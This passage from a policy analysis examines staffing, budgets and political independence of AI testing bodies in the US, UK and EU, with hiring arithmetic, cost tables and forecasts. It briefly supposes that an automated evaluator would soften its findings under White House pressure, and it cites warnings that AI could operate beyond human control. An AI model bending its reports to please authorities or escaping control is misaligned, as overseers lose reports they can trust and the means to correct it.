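The US government's AI testing centre, CAISSI, is younger and much smaller than the CFPB, and turnover among its directors disrupted it without a mass layoff. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. In November the head of the centre's parent institute was also acting as its director, according to ABC News.

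The centre also stopped publishing test results. On 1 May it had released an evaluation of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By June newspapers were reporting that the White House had told it to stop publishing, and in August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Around the same time, the government was changing who does the testing. A presidential order of 2 June directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks.

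The centre has good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. That doesn't justify withholding findings about less dangerous weaknesses. A ban on publishing also makes the centre a worse employer, because its researchers lose a way to show their skill to colleagues and future employers, which is one of the few attractions a low-paying laboratory can offer.

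In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a story from the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to AI decision-making.

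In November, an Associated Press article carried by ABC News described a looser arrangement. Two former officials said that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The reports may describe two stages of the same change. Informal reporting is harder for Congress to oversee than a formal transfer, because no document has to state who can change a finding.

Critics fear that the White House could soften CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. AISI's experience gives some support to the second view, since it has been close to the prime minister's office from the start and has received far more money than CAISI. But AISI also kept publishing, and its funding came early, when its first leaders were still recruiting. CAISI has so far moved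 closer to the president without any announced increase in its budget.

An agency's place in government also affects whether it keeps its staff. Civil servants in the Commerce Department usually keep their jobs when a new president arrives, while much of the White House staff leaves. At a centre that can afford only a few dozen people, three officials are a large share of senior management. If they become closely identified with one administration, the next may not want their advice.

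### Why the budget figures differ

ABC News puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year and says that this is about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Other comparisons look much more dramatic. Much of the difference comes from what each figure covers:

| Figure | What it measures | Compared with CAISSI's $10 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £66 million (about $89 million) | AISI's yearly budget, as AISI gives it | About nine times |
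| £360 million (about $484 million) | Government backing for AISI, as The New York Times reported it | About 48 times |

The £360 million is about five and a half times AISI's stated yearly budget, so it probably covers several years. Comparing it with one year of American spending would exaggerate the gap. The exchange rate explains part of the smaller difference between eight and nine times.

American figures can mislead in similar ways. The Biden administration asked Congress for roughly $50 million for the centre's work in fiscal 2025, but a request shows only what an administration wanted. The centre's allocation also excludes what other agencies spend on testing models, including the intelligence and cybersecurity agencies that the June order put in charge of classified tests. The US government may therefore spend much more than $10 million a year on this work, though a researcher considering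 a job at CAISI will care mostly about the centre's own budget.

### Which protections held

| | EPA | CFPB | CAISSI | AISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duties set by statute | Yes, in several laws | Yes | No | No |
| Money from outside the yearly budget | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed term in law for its leader | No | Five years, but the president can dismiss the director | No | No |
| Support from both main parties | Strong by 1983, weaker by 2025 | Weak | Some | Yes |
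| Losses | 17% of staff, 1980–83 | Almost 40% of staff, January 2025 to July 2026 | Two directors in 2026 | Chief scientist and chief technology officer, for personal reasons |

The CFPB's staff had a statute they could enforce in court. CAISI's leaders had nothing comparable, which is one reason some members of Congress have proposed bills to give the centre a legal basis. But courts act slowly, and they can more easily forbid a dismissal than order an agency to do good work. Precise duties are easier to enforce. A judge would find it much easier to enforce a duty to examine each large bank every year than a duty to supervise banks well. The CFPB's founding law requires a complaint telephone line, and Judge Jackson specifically ordered the bureau to keep it running in her injunction.

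The CFPB's independent funding has fared better in court than in Congress. In 2025 the administration argued that the Federal Reserve, which had been running at a loss, had no earnings the bureau could lawfully draw on. At least three judges have rejected this attempt to stop the money, most recently in September 2026 (Berry (2026), *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). But in July 2025 Congress had already lowered the cap on the bureau's funding through a budget bill that needed only a simple majority. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *GAO details CFPB reorganization, funding cuts and litigation* (2026) describes the change as effectively halving the cap.

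The CFPB director's fixed term gave very little protection. Congress had allowed the president to dismiss the director only for misconduct or neglect, but the Supreme Court struck down that limit in 2020. President Trump dismissed Rohit Chopra in February 2025, about 20 months before his five-year term ended. Vought then served as acting director for 18 months without Senate confirmation, partly because an earlier nomination extended the time he could serve (Berry (2026), in *Trump picks Brian Johnson, former CFPB No. 2, to lead bureau*). When his time ran out in August 2026, the bureau's chief legal officer became acting director (Berry (2026), in *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*). A fixed term offers more protection if the law also limits who can serve as acting head and for how long.

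Cross-party support seems to have mattered most. The EPA recovered in 1983 because members of both parties, and eventually the White House, wanted to restore its reputation. AISI has no statute or income of its own, but it has survived a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister since Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it. Ministers under Keir Starmer changed its name and emphasis, and Andy Burnham's government still supports it.

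AISI may have been easy to support because it regulates nobody. The CFPB costs some firms a great deal of money, so a political party close to those firms has a lasting reason to oppose it. An AI institute that gained the power to block a product might lose some of its supporters.

Support from one or two legislators is much weaker protection. In a June 2026 letter, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, praised CAISSI's experts and asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible. He argued that public tests of Chinese models help American companies avoid unsafe ones (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Five months after Budd's letter, the centre had still not resumed publication. The White House could ignore his request because no law required the centre to publish anything.

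## A staffing plan for an AI oversight body, worked through with numbers

The EU AI Office's safety unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began in August 2026. The think tank Pour Demain wants the EU to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose AI models by 2030. According to Christoph, Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for its enforcement work.

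That work is growing. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for these models, according to Transformer. Companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information, which the office's staff must write and follow up. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, would also make the office the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Forkast also lists inspections of company premises, public complaints and a whistleblower channel among the office's duties.

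None of this establishes 160 as the exact number needed. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 for at least 200 people in the office's safety and compliance units together. Pour Demain's target may also cover both units, which had 71 staff in August 2026. This plan applies the target to the safety unit alone, which requires more hiring.

### How many people to hire

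The calculation needs several assumptions:

| Assumption | Value | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start and end | 36 staff on 1 August 2026, 160 on 1 August 2030 | The later of two possible readings of "by 2030" |
| Attrition | 0%, 20% or 35% a year | The office publishes no rate |
| Pattern of hiring | The same number each year, arriving just before the August count | Simplifies the arithmetic |
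| Time to hire | Six months | Hiring at the office takes "several months" |
| Time to learn the job | One year | Optimistic, judging by the SEC's experience |

With no departures, the unit has to add 124 people in four years, or 31 a year. With 20% attrition, the steps are:

1. Of the original 36 staff, 0.8⁴ or 41% are still there in 2030, which is 14.7 people.
2. If the unit hires H people a year, it keeps 0.512H from the first year, 0.64H from the second, 0.8H from the third and all of the fourth. That adds up to 2.952H.
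3. So 14.7 + 2.952H = 160, and H is about 49.

The same method gives 65 hires a year at 35% attrition.

| Attrition | Hires a year | Total hires | Leavers | Staff past their first year in August 2030 | Hires a year to stay at 160 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 31 | 124 | 0 | 129 | 0 |
| 20% | 49 | 197 | 73 | 111 | 32 |
| 35% | 65 | 262 | 138 | 95 | 56 |

The number of hires needed each year depends more on the deadline than on the starting headcount. If the target covers both enforcement units and the count starts from 71, the office needs 44 hires a year at 20% attrition and 63 at 35%. The starting headcount makes less difference because most of the original staff will have left by 2030 at either rate. If "by 2030" means January 2030 and the office has time for only three yearly rounds of hiring, the safety unit needs 58 hires a year at 20% attrition.

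The true attrition rate is unknown. Transformer found that at least two members of the AI Office moved to AISI in 2025, but two departures from an office of more than 100 people are weak evidence about attrition in the safety unit. The contract agents due in 2027 can stay for at most six years, so few of them will reach that limit before 2030.

### What they would cost

The office's job advertisements in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, according to Transformer. The middle of that range is about €75,000. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, uses a higher salary of $195,200 (about €165,000) for technical staff at the American testing centre. The institute multiplies salaries by 1.8 to cover benefits and general running costs, then adds 10% for other overheads. It adds a further 10% of that total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. Applying its method to an office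 in Brussels is a further assumption.

| Yearly cost of 160 staff | At €75,000 each | At €165,000 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salaries | €12.0 million | €26.4 million |
| With benefits and running costs (× 1.8) | €21.6 million | €47.5 million |
| With other overheads (+ 10%) | €23.8 million | €52.3 million |
| With contracts and computing (+ 18%) | €28.0 million | €61.7 million |

The higher total is a third more than the €46.5 million the AI Office started with for all its work. The method probably overstates the difference between the two columns because it ties office and computing costs to pay, although neither depends on how much staff earn.

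If the higher salary cut attrition from 35% to 20%, which is a generous assumption, the unit would avoid about 65 departures over the four years. Its staff would work about 425 person-years, so paying an extra €90,000 for each would cost €38 million, or roughly €590,000 per departure avoided. That is expensive, and more than the SEC's $400,000. Better applicants might justify some of the cost, but a narrower scheme looks more sensible. Paying an extra €90,000 for the 40 hardest posts to fill would cost €3.6 million a year in salaries.

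András Baneth, the consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the EU's rigid pay scales leave little room to attract people from industry. The Commission would need a legal basis to pay the office's technical staff an allowance like AISI's, and staff who did not get it would presumably object.

### Filling the posts without swamping the unit

If the unit hires 49 people a year and each appointment takes six months, it will have about 25 recruitments open at any time. Once it reaches 160 staff, 20% attrition means 32 people leave each year. If each post then stays empty for six months, 16 are vacant on an average day, so the budget has to provide for 176 authorised posts to keep 160 filled.

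The first year is the hardest. Of the 36 original staff, about 29 would remain, and they would have to choose and train 49 newcomers. If each appointment takes 45 hours of interviews and marking, and each newcomer needs a tenth of an experienced colleague's year, recruitment and training would take up the equivalent of about six of the 29 working full time, just as the unit opens its first cases.

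A rising intake would spread this burden better. The unit could reach 160 by growing at the same percentage each year, about 45%:

| Year to August | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hires, level plan | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Hires, rising plan | 23 | 34 | 49 | 72 |
| Newcomers per remaining colleague, level plan | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Newcomers per remaining colleague, rising plan | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

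The rising plan also needs fewer recruits, about 180 instead of 197, because fewer people join early and then leave. But it ends with only 88 staff past their first year, compared with 111. Its largest intake comes last, when the alarm of 2026 may have faded and a new EU budget will be in force.

The rising plan is still the better choice, mainly because the Commission's existing call for about 40 contract agents could supply almost all the staff it needs in the first year. If the safety unit got half of them, it would have 20 of the 23 people it needs, though some would arrive late. The level plan would require more than twice as many, and nobody has advertised for them.

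The unit should also hire for a range of expertise. Agence Europe reported that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That suits the incidents of 2026, but if the unit hires only more people with those backgrounds, it will be short of biologists and of researchers who study how models are trained.

### Which work could go outside

An invented division of the 160 posts shows how far contractors and other public bodies could reduce the hiring.

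| Work | Posts | Could it go outside? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designing and updating tests | 45 | About half |
| Running tests on new models | 30 | About a third, for established tests |
| Reading companies' reports and answers | 30 | No |
| Investigations and inspections | 25 | No |
| Incident response and monitoring | 12 | Very little |
| Management and support | 18 | Very little |

On these figures, outsiders could do the work of about 32 people. If four employees supervised them, the unit would need 132 staff instead of 160. At 20% attrition, it would then need to hire about 40 people a year instead of 49.

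The Institute for Progress makes similar choices for the American centre. It expects other agencies to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and it leaves much of the research on hidden flaws in models to outsiders. It assigns few staff to measuring models' general ability, which companies already do well. The EU's office would probably have to ask national governments for much of the weapons expertise, and some would be reluctant to share it.

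Contractors are also expensive. At an assumed €250,000 a year each, 32 full-time specialists would cost €8 million. The budget above allows only €2.4 million or €5.2 million for contracts, depending on the salary level, so outsourcing on this scale would ease recruitment but exceed the contracts budget.

### What others think an AI testing body costs

In the United States, people have argued mostly about money. The Institute for Progress costed two versions of the centre now called CAISSI. A "limited" version, at $26 million a year, would run basic tests and write baseline standards. An "equipped" version, at $84 million a year, would carry out all the tasks set for the centre in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The institute grouped those tasks into four areas, estimated the staff each would need and checked its estimates with evaluation organisations.

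Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, sponsors a bill that would give the centre a basis in law. The House science committee advanced it in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the bill provides $20 million a year, but that Obernolte thinks the centre will need "closer to $100 million". He had offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

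Dividing each budget by the Institute for Progress's full cost per person, about $454,000 with contracts and computing included, gives a rough idea of what it would buy:

| Yearly budget | Amount | Staff it could support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Congress's appropriation for fiscal 2026 | $10 million | 22 |
| Obernolte's bill | $20 million | 44 |
| Limited version, Institute for Progress | $26 million | 57 |
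| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
| Equipped version, Institute for Progress | $84 million | 185 |
| Obernolte's own estimate | About $100 million | 220 |

The larger estimates are close to Pour Demain's 160 and Voss's 200. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the estimates are not independent. The Institute for Progress compared its staffing with AISI's, and anyone sizing such a body in 2026 would look at AISI first.

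The institute assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, which doesn't match AISI very well, although the institute describes it as in line with AISI. AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, of whom only about 90 were technical. Many of the others were presumably policy specialists or programme managers, whom the institute may count elsewhere in its plan. If they do work that the American centre would also need, $84 million is too low.

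The institute also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. That figure is a poor guide to what the country needs to spend, because testing a model doesn't cost ten times as much in a country with ten times the budget.

A more doubtful assumption is the Institute for Progress's expectation that most tests will run for many years before they need major updates, which would free engineers for other work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that two OpenAI systems recently beat AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours. This suggests that tests may need major updates sooner, so an AI body should expect to keep paying test designers.

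### What current proposals would require of staff

The US bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but $20 million would support only about 44 people. Whether that is enough depends on what else Congress asks them to do. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed a proposed framework that would require the centre to evaluate every frontier model before release. The evaluators could not block a model, and if they missed a deadline, the developer could release it anyway. The institute pointed out that such a requirement binds companies only to the extent that the centre has the capacity to carry out the evaluations.

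Suppose five developers each release six important models a year, and a proper evaluation takes six people four weeks. The centre then needs about 16 full-time testers in an average month. If all five developers submit a model in the same month, it needs 30, which leaves a centre with 44 staff only 14 people for everything else. A developer that knew this could choose to submit in a busy month. One remedy might be to pause the evaluation deadline while the centre waits for information, and another might be to give the centre a reserve of contractors.

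The Institute for Security and Technology also questions whether private assessors should do the testing. With only about five leading laboratories, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry. Anthropic prefers outside evaluators. Its June 2026 framework (Anthropic, 2026) would require developers to use them and answer to the government for the results. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook for the AI age*, developers would publish risk reports at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. To stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, the government would rate evaluators and assign them.

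This model would need fewer public employees, but they would have to be just as skilled. Five developers would produce at least ten risk reports a year, which two or three people could read carefully. Rating the evaluators is much harder, because the agency has to redo some of their tests to find out which evaluators are good. The FAA had only 24 engineers to oversee about 1,500 Boeing representatives, and an AI agency on this model could end up in the same position even if no company broke a rule.

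Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators with employee-like access as one of them. Amodei runs one of the companies such a law would cover, though this principle would reduce his company's privacy.

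If the evaluators were public employees, placing four at each of five laboratories would take 20 people, or 25 with cover for leave and training, which is about a sixth of a unit of 160. The nearest precedent, the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, suggests moving evaluators between sites and giving them specialists to call. Unlike most nuclear inspectors, however, the evaluators would work beside people who earn many times their salary, at a company that would like to hire them away. At 35% annual attrition, the agency would have to replace about nine of the 25 each year, and each person who left would know about a laboratory's unreleased work. The agency would therefore need to settle its cooling-off rules before it placed anyone.

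Amodei also wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). The length of the wait directly affects how many staff the agency needs. An evaluation that takes 120 person-days of work needs 12 people to finish in 14 calendar days, three in 60 days and two in 90. Some tests cannot be compressed or spread out this neatly, but a longer wait would clearly help a small agency without adding to the salaries the public pays.

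Britain has decided not to create a new regulator for now. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that he wanted international agreement before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes to reach it at the G20 summit in November 2027. His principles include independent verification of AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test models before release because Britain might lose access to them. Officials also fear that a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American models, according to a Guardian report relayed by Constantin.

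The fear is reasonable, given how AISI lost some access in September. But it also means that AISI can keep its expertise only if nobody uses that expertise to refuse a company anything. AISI accepts that role, and wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. The government has nevertheless sought some reserve powers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause tabled in October for a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

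AISI will have more to do whether or not Parliament passes the inspection clause. The government has offered AISI's help to other countries and to developers who want independent evaluations, and has asked it for technical proposals before the next G20 meeting. If 15 of its roughly 100 technical staff worked on this full time, AISI would have to hire 15 more or test less. If the clause passed, the government would also need investigators and lawyers, whom a research institute has had little reason to recruit. The government could put them in a separate body so that AISI's testers stayed on friendly terms with the companies, but this would split a small pool of experts.

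### Could AI tools do the work instead?

A body that cannot hire enough evaluators might buy software to help the ones it has. Much of their work suits AI tools. The Institute for Progress notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether the model solved a problem properly or the question was flawed. A language model can read those pages in minutes.

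Suppose tools make 60% of an evaluator's work four times as fast and do not change the other 40%, which includes interviews, legal decisions and arguments with companies. Suppose also that checking the tools' output takes a tenth of the evaluator's former time. A job that took 100 hours then takes:

40 + 60 ÷ 4 + 10 = 65 hours

With the tools, the 36 people in the safety unit could do the work of 55. The work planned for 160 people would need 104, and at 20% attrition the body would hire 30 people a year instead of 49. Even if the tools took no time, the job would still take 50 hours, so the 36 could do the work of at most 72.

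That is a large saving, worth more than any pay rise discussed above. But the developers use the same tools to build models faster and write longer reports. If the workload grew by half, the unit would again need 156 people.

The agency also needs staff to check its AI tools, and they must be able to do the evaluations without them. The best tools come from the companies under supervision. If a regulator uses a developer's model to judge that developer's next model, both could miss the same faults, and the developer could withdraw access. AISI warned in its November letter to Burnham that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", which also applies to the models used for inspection. An agency can reduce these risks by using tools from several developers, running at least one on its own computers, and mixing old cases with known faults into the tools' work. Human evaluators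 should also redo a random sample of the evaluations without the tools.

Automated tools could reduce that supply of people, because new evaluators learn by doing routine checks, which an agency would automate first. The agency may have to give trainees work that software could do faster, much as pilots still practise landing by hand.

Human staff also help protect an agency from political pressure. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that civil servants and soldiers are a significant check on the executive, because their values and interests often differ from the president's. A human tester whose superiors change a finding can object, resign or tell a legislature, but an automated evaluator at CAISI would write a softer report if the White House wanted one.

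### How far the older agencies are a guide

Three differences make the record of earlier agencies less useful for AI.

The most obvious difference is pay. The gap between government and industry salaries is far wider in AI than in the professions that earlier regulators recruited, so results from the SEC, where a raise of 8% or 11% was large enough to matter, probably do not carry over.

A few companies hold most of the knowledge about AI, so recruits tend to come from, and return to, the firms under supervision. The FAA is a good precedent because it dealt with a handful of aircraft makers, and its engineers had few other places to learn the work. The SEC is a poor comparison because its field includes thousands of firms and many law practices.

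The most important difference is the pace of technical change. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). At a doubling time of five months, those tasks become about 12 times longer in the 18 months between advertising a post and the recruit's first anniversary. No earlier regulator faced change at a comparable pace. A job description for an AI evaluator may be out of date by the time the recruit can work alone, so the agency should hire for the ability to learn and train staff continuously.

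Other parts of earlier agencies' experience should apply well to an AI body. CAISI hires under the same federal rules as the EPA, and the AI Office follows the same staff regulations as the rest of the European Commission. Budgets and elections can damage an AI body in the ways they damaged the CFPB, and someone who tests AI models has much the same reasons as a patent examiner to please a future employer.

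The record is therefore a better guide to delays, departures and political risk than to what expertise a given salary will buy or how long that expertise will last. For the safety unit, this means the plan's hiring numbers are fairly reliable once the attrition rate is known, but any estimate of the 160 people's productivity is much less reliable.

### Five predictions

These forecasts rest on that reading of the record, and the percentages are rough judgements. The Commission's call for 2027 is too small to put the safety unit on the level plan, so a count of 70 or more by the end of that year would suggest that EU hiring rules are less of an obstacle than they have seemed. In Washington, support for a larger testing centre is broad but has so far produced only a request for $27 million. British ministers have just argued against compulsory testing and tied their plans to a summit in late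 2027. The AISI forecast tests whether AI tools replace evaluators. The 2030 forecast is the most politically uncertain, since a serious accident could bring in money and people much faster than any agency in the record received them.

| Date | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 September 2027 | Congress will have appropriated less than $50 million to CAISSI for fiscal 2027 | 85% | A spending law that gives the centre $50 million or more for that year |
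| 31 December 2027 | The EU's AI safety unit will have fewer than 70 staff | 85% | A Commission count of 70 or more, excluding outside contractors |
| 31 December 2027 | Britain will have no legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release | 80% | Such a duty in force |
| 31 December 2028 | AISI will have more than 100 technical staff | 80% | A published count of 100 or fewer |
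| 1 August 2030 | The EU's AI safety unit will have fewer than 160 staff | 80% | A Commission count of 160 or more, without a merger with another unit |
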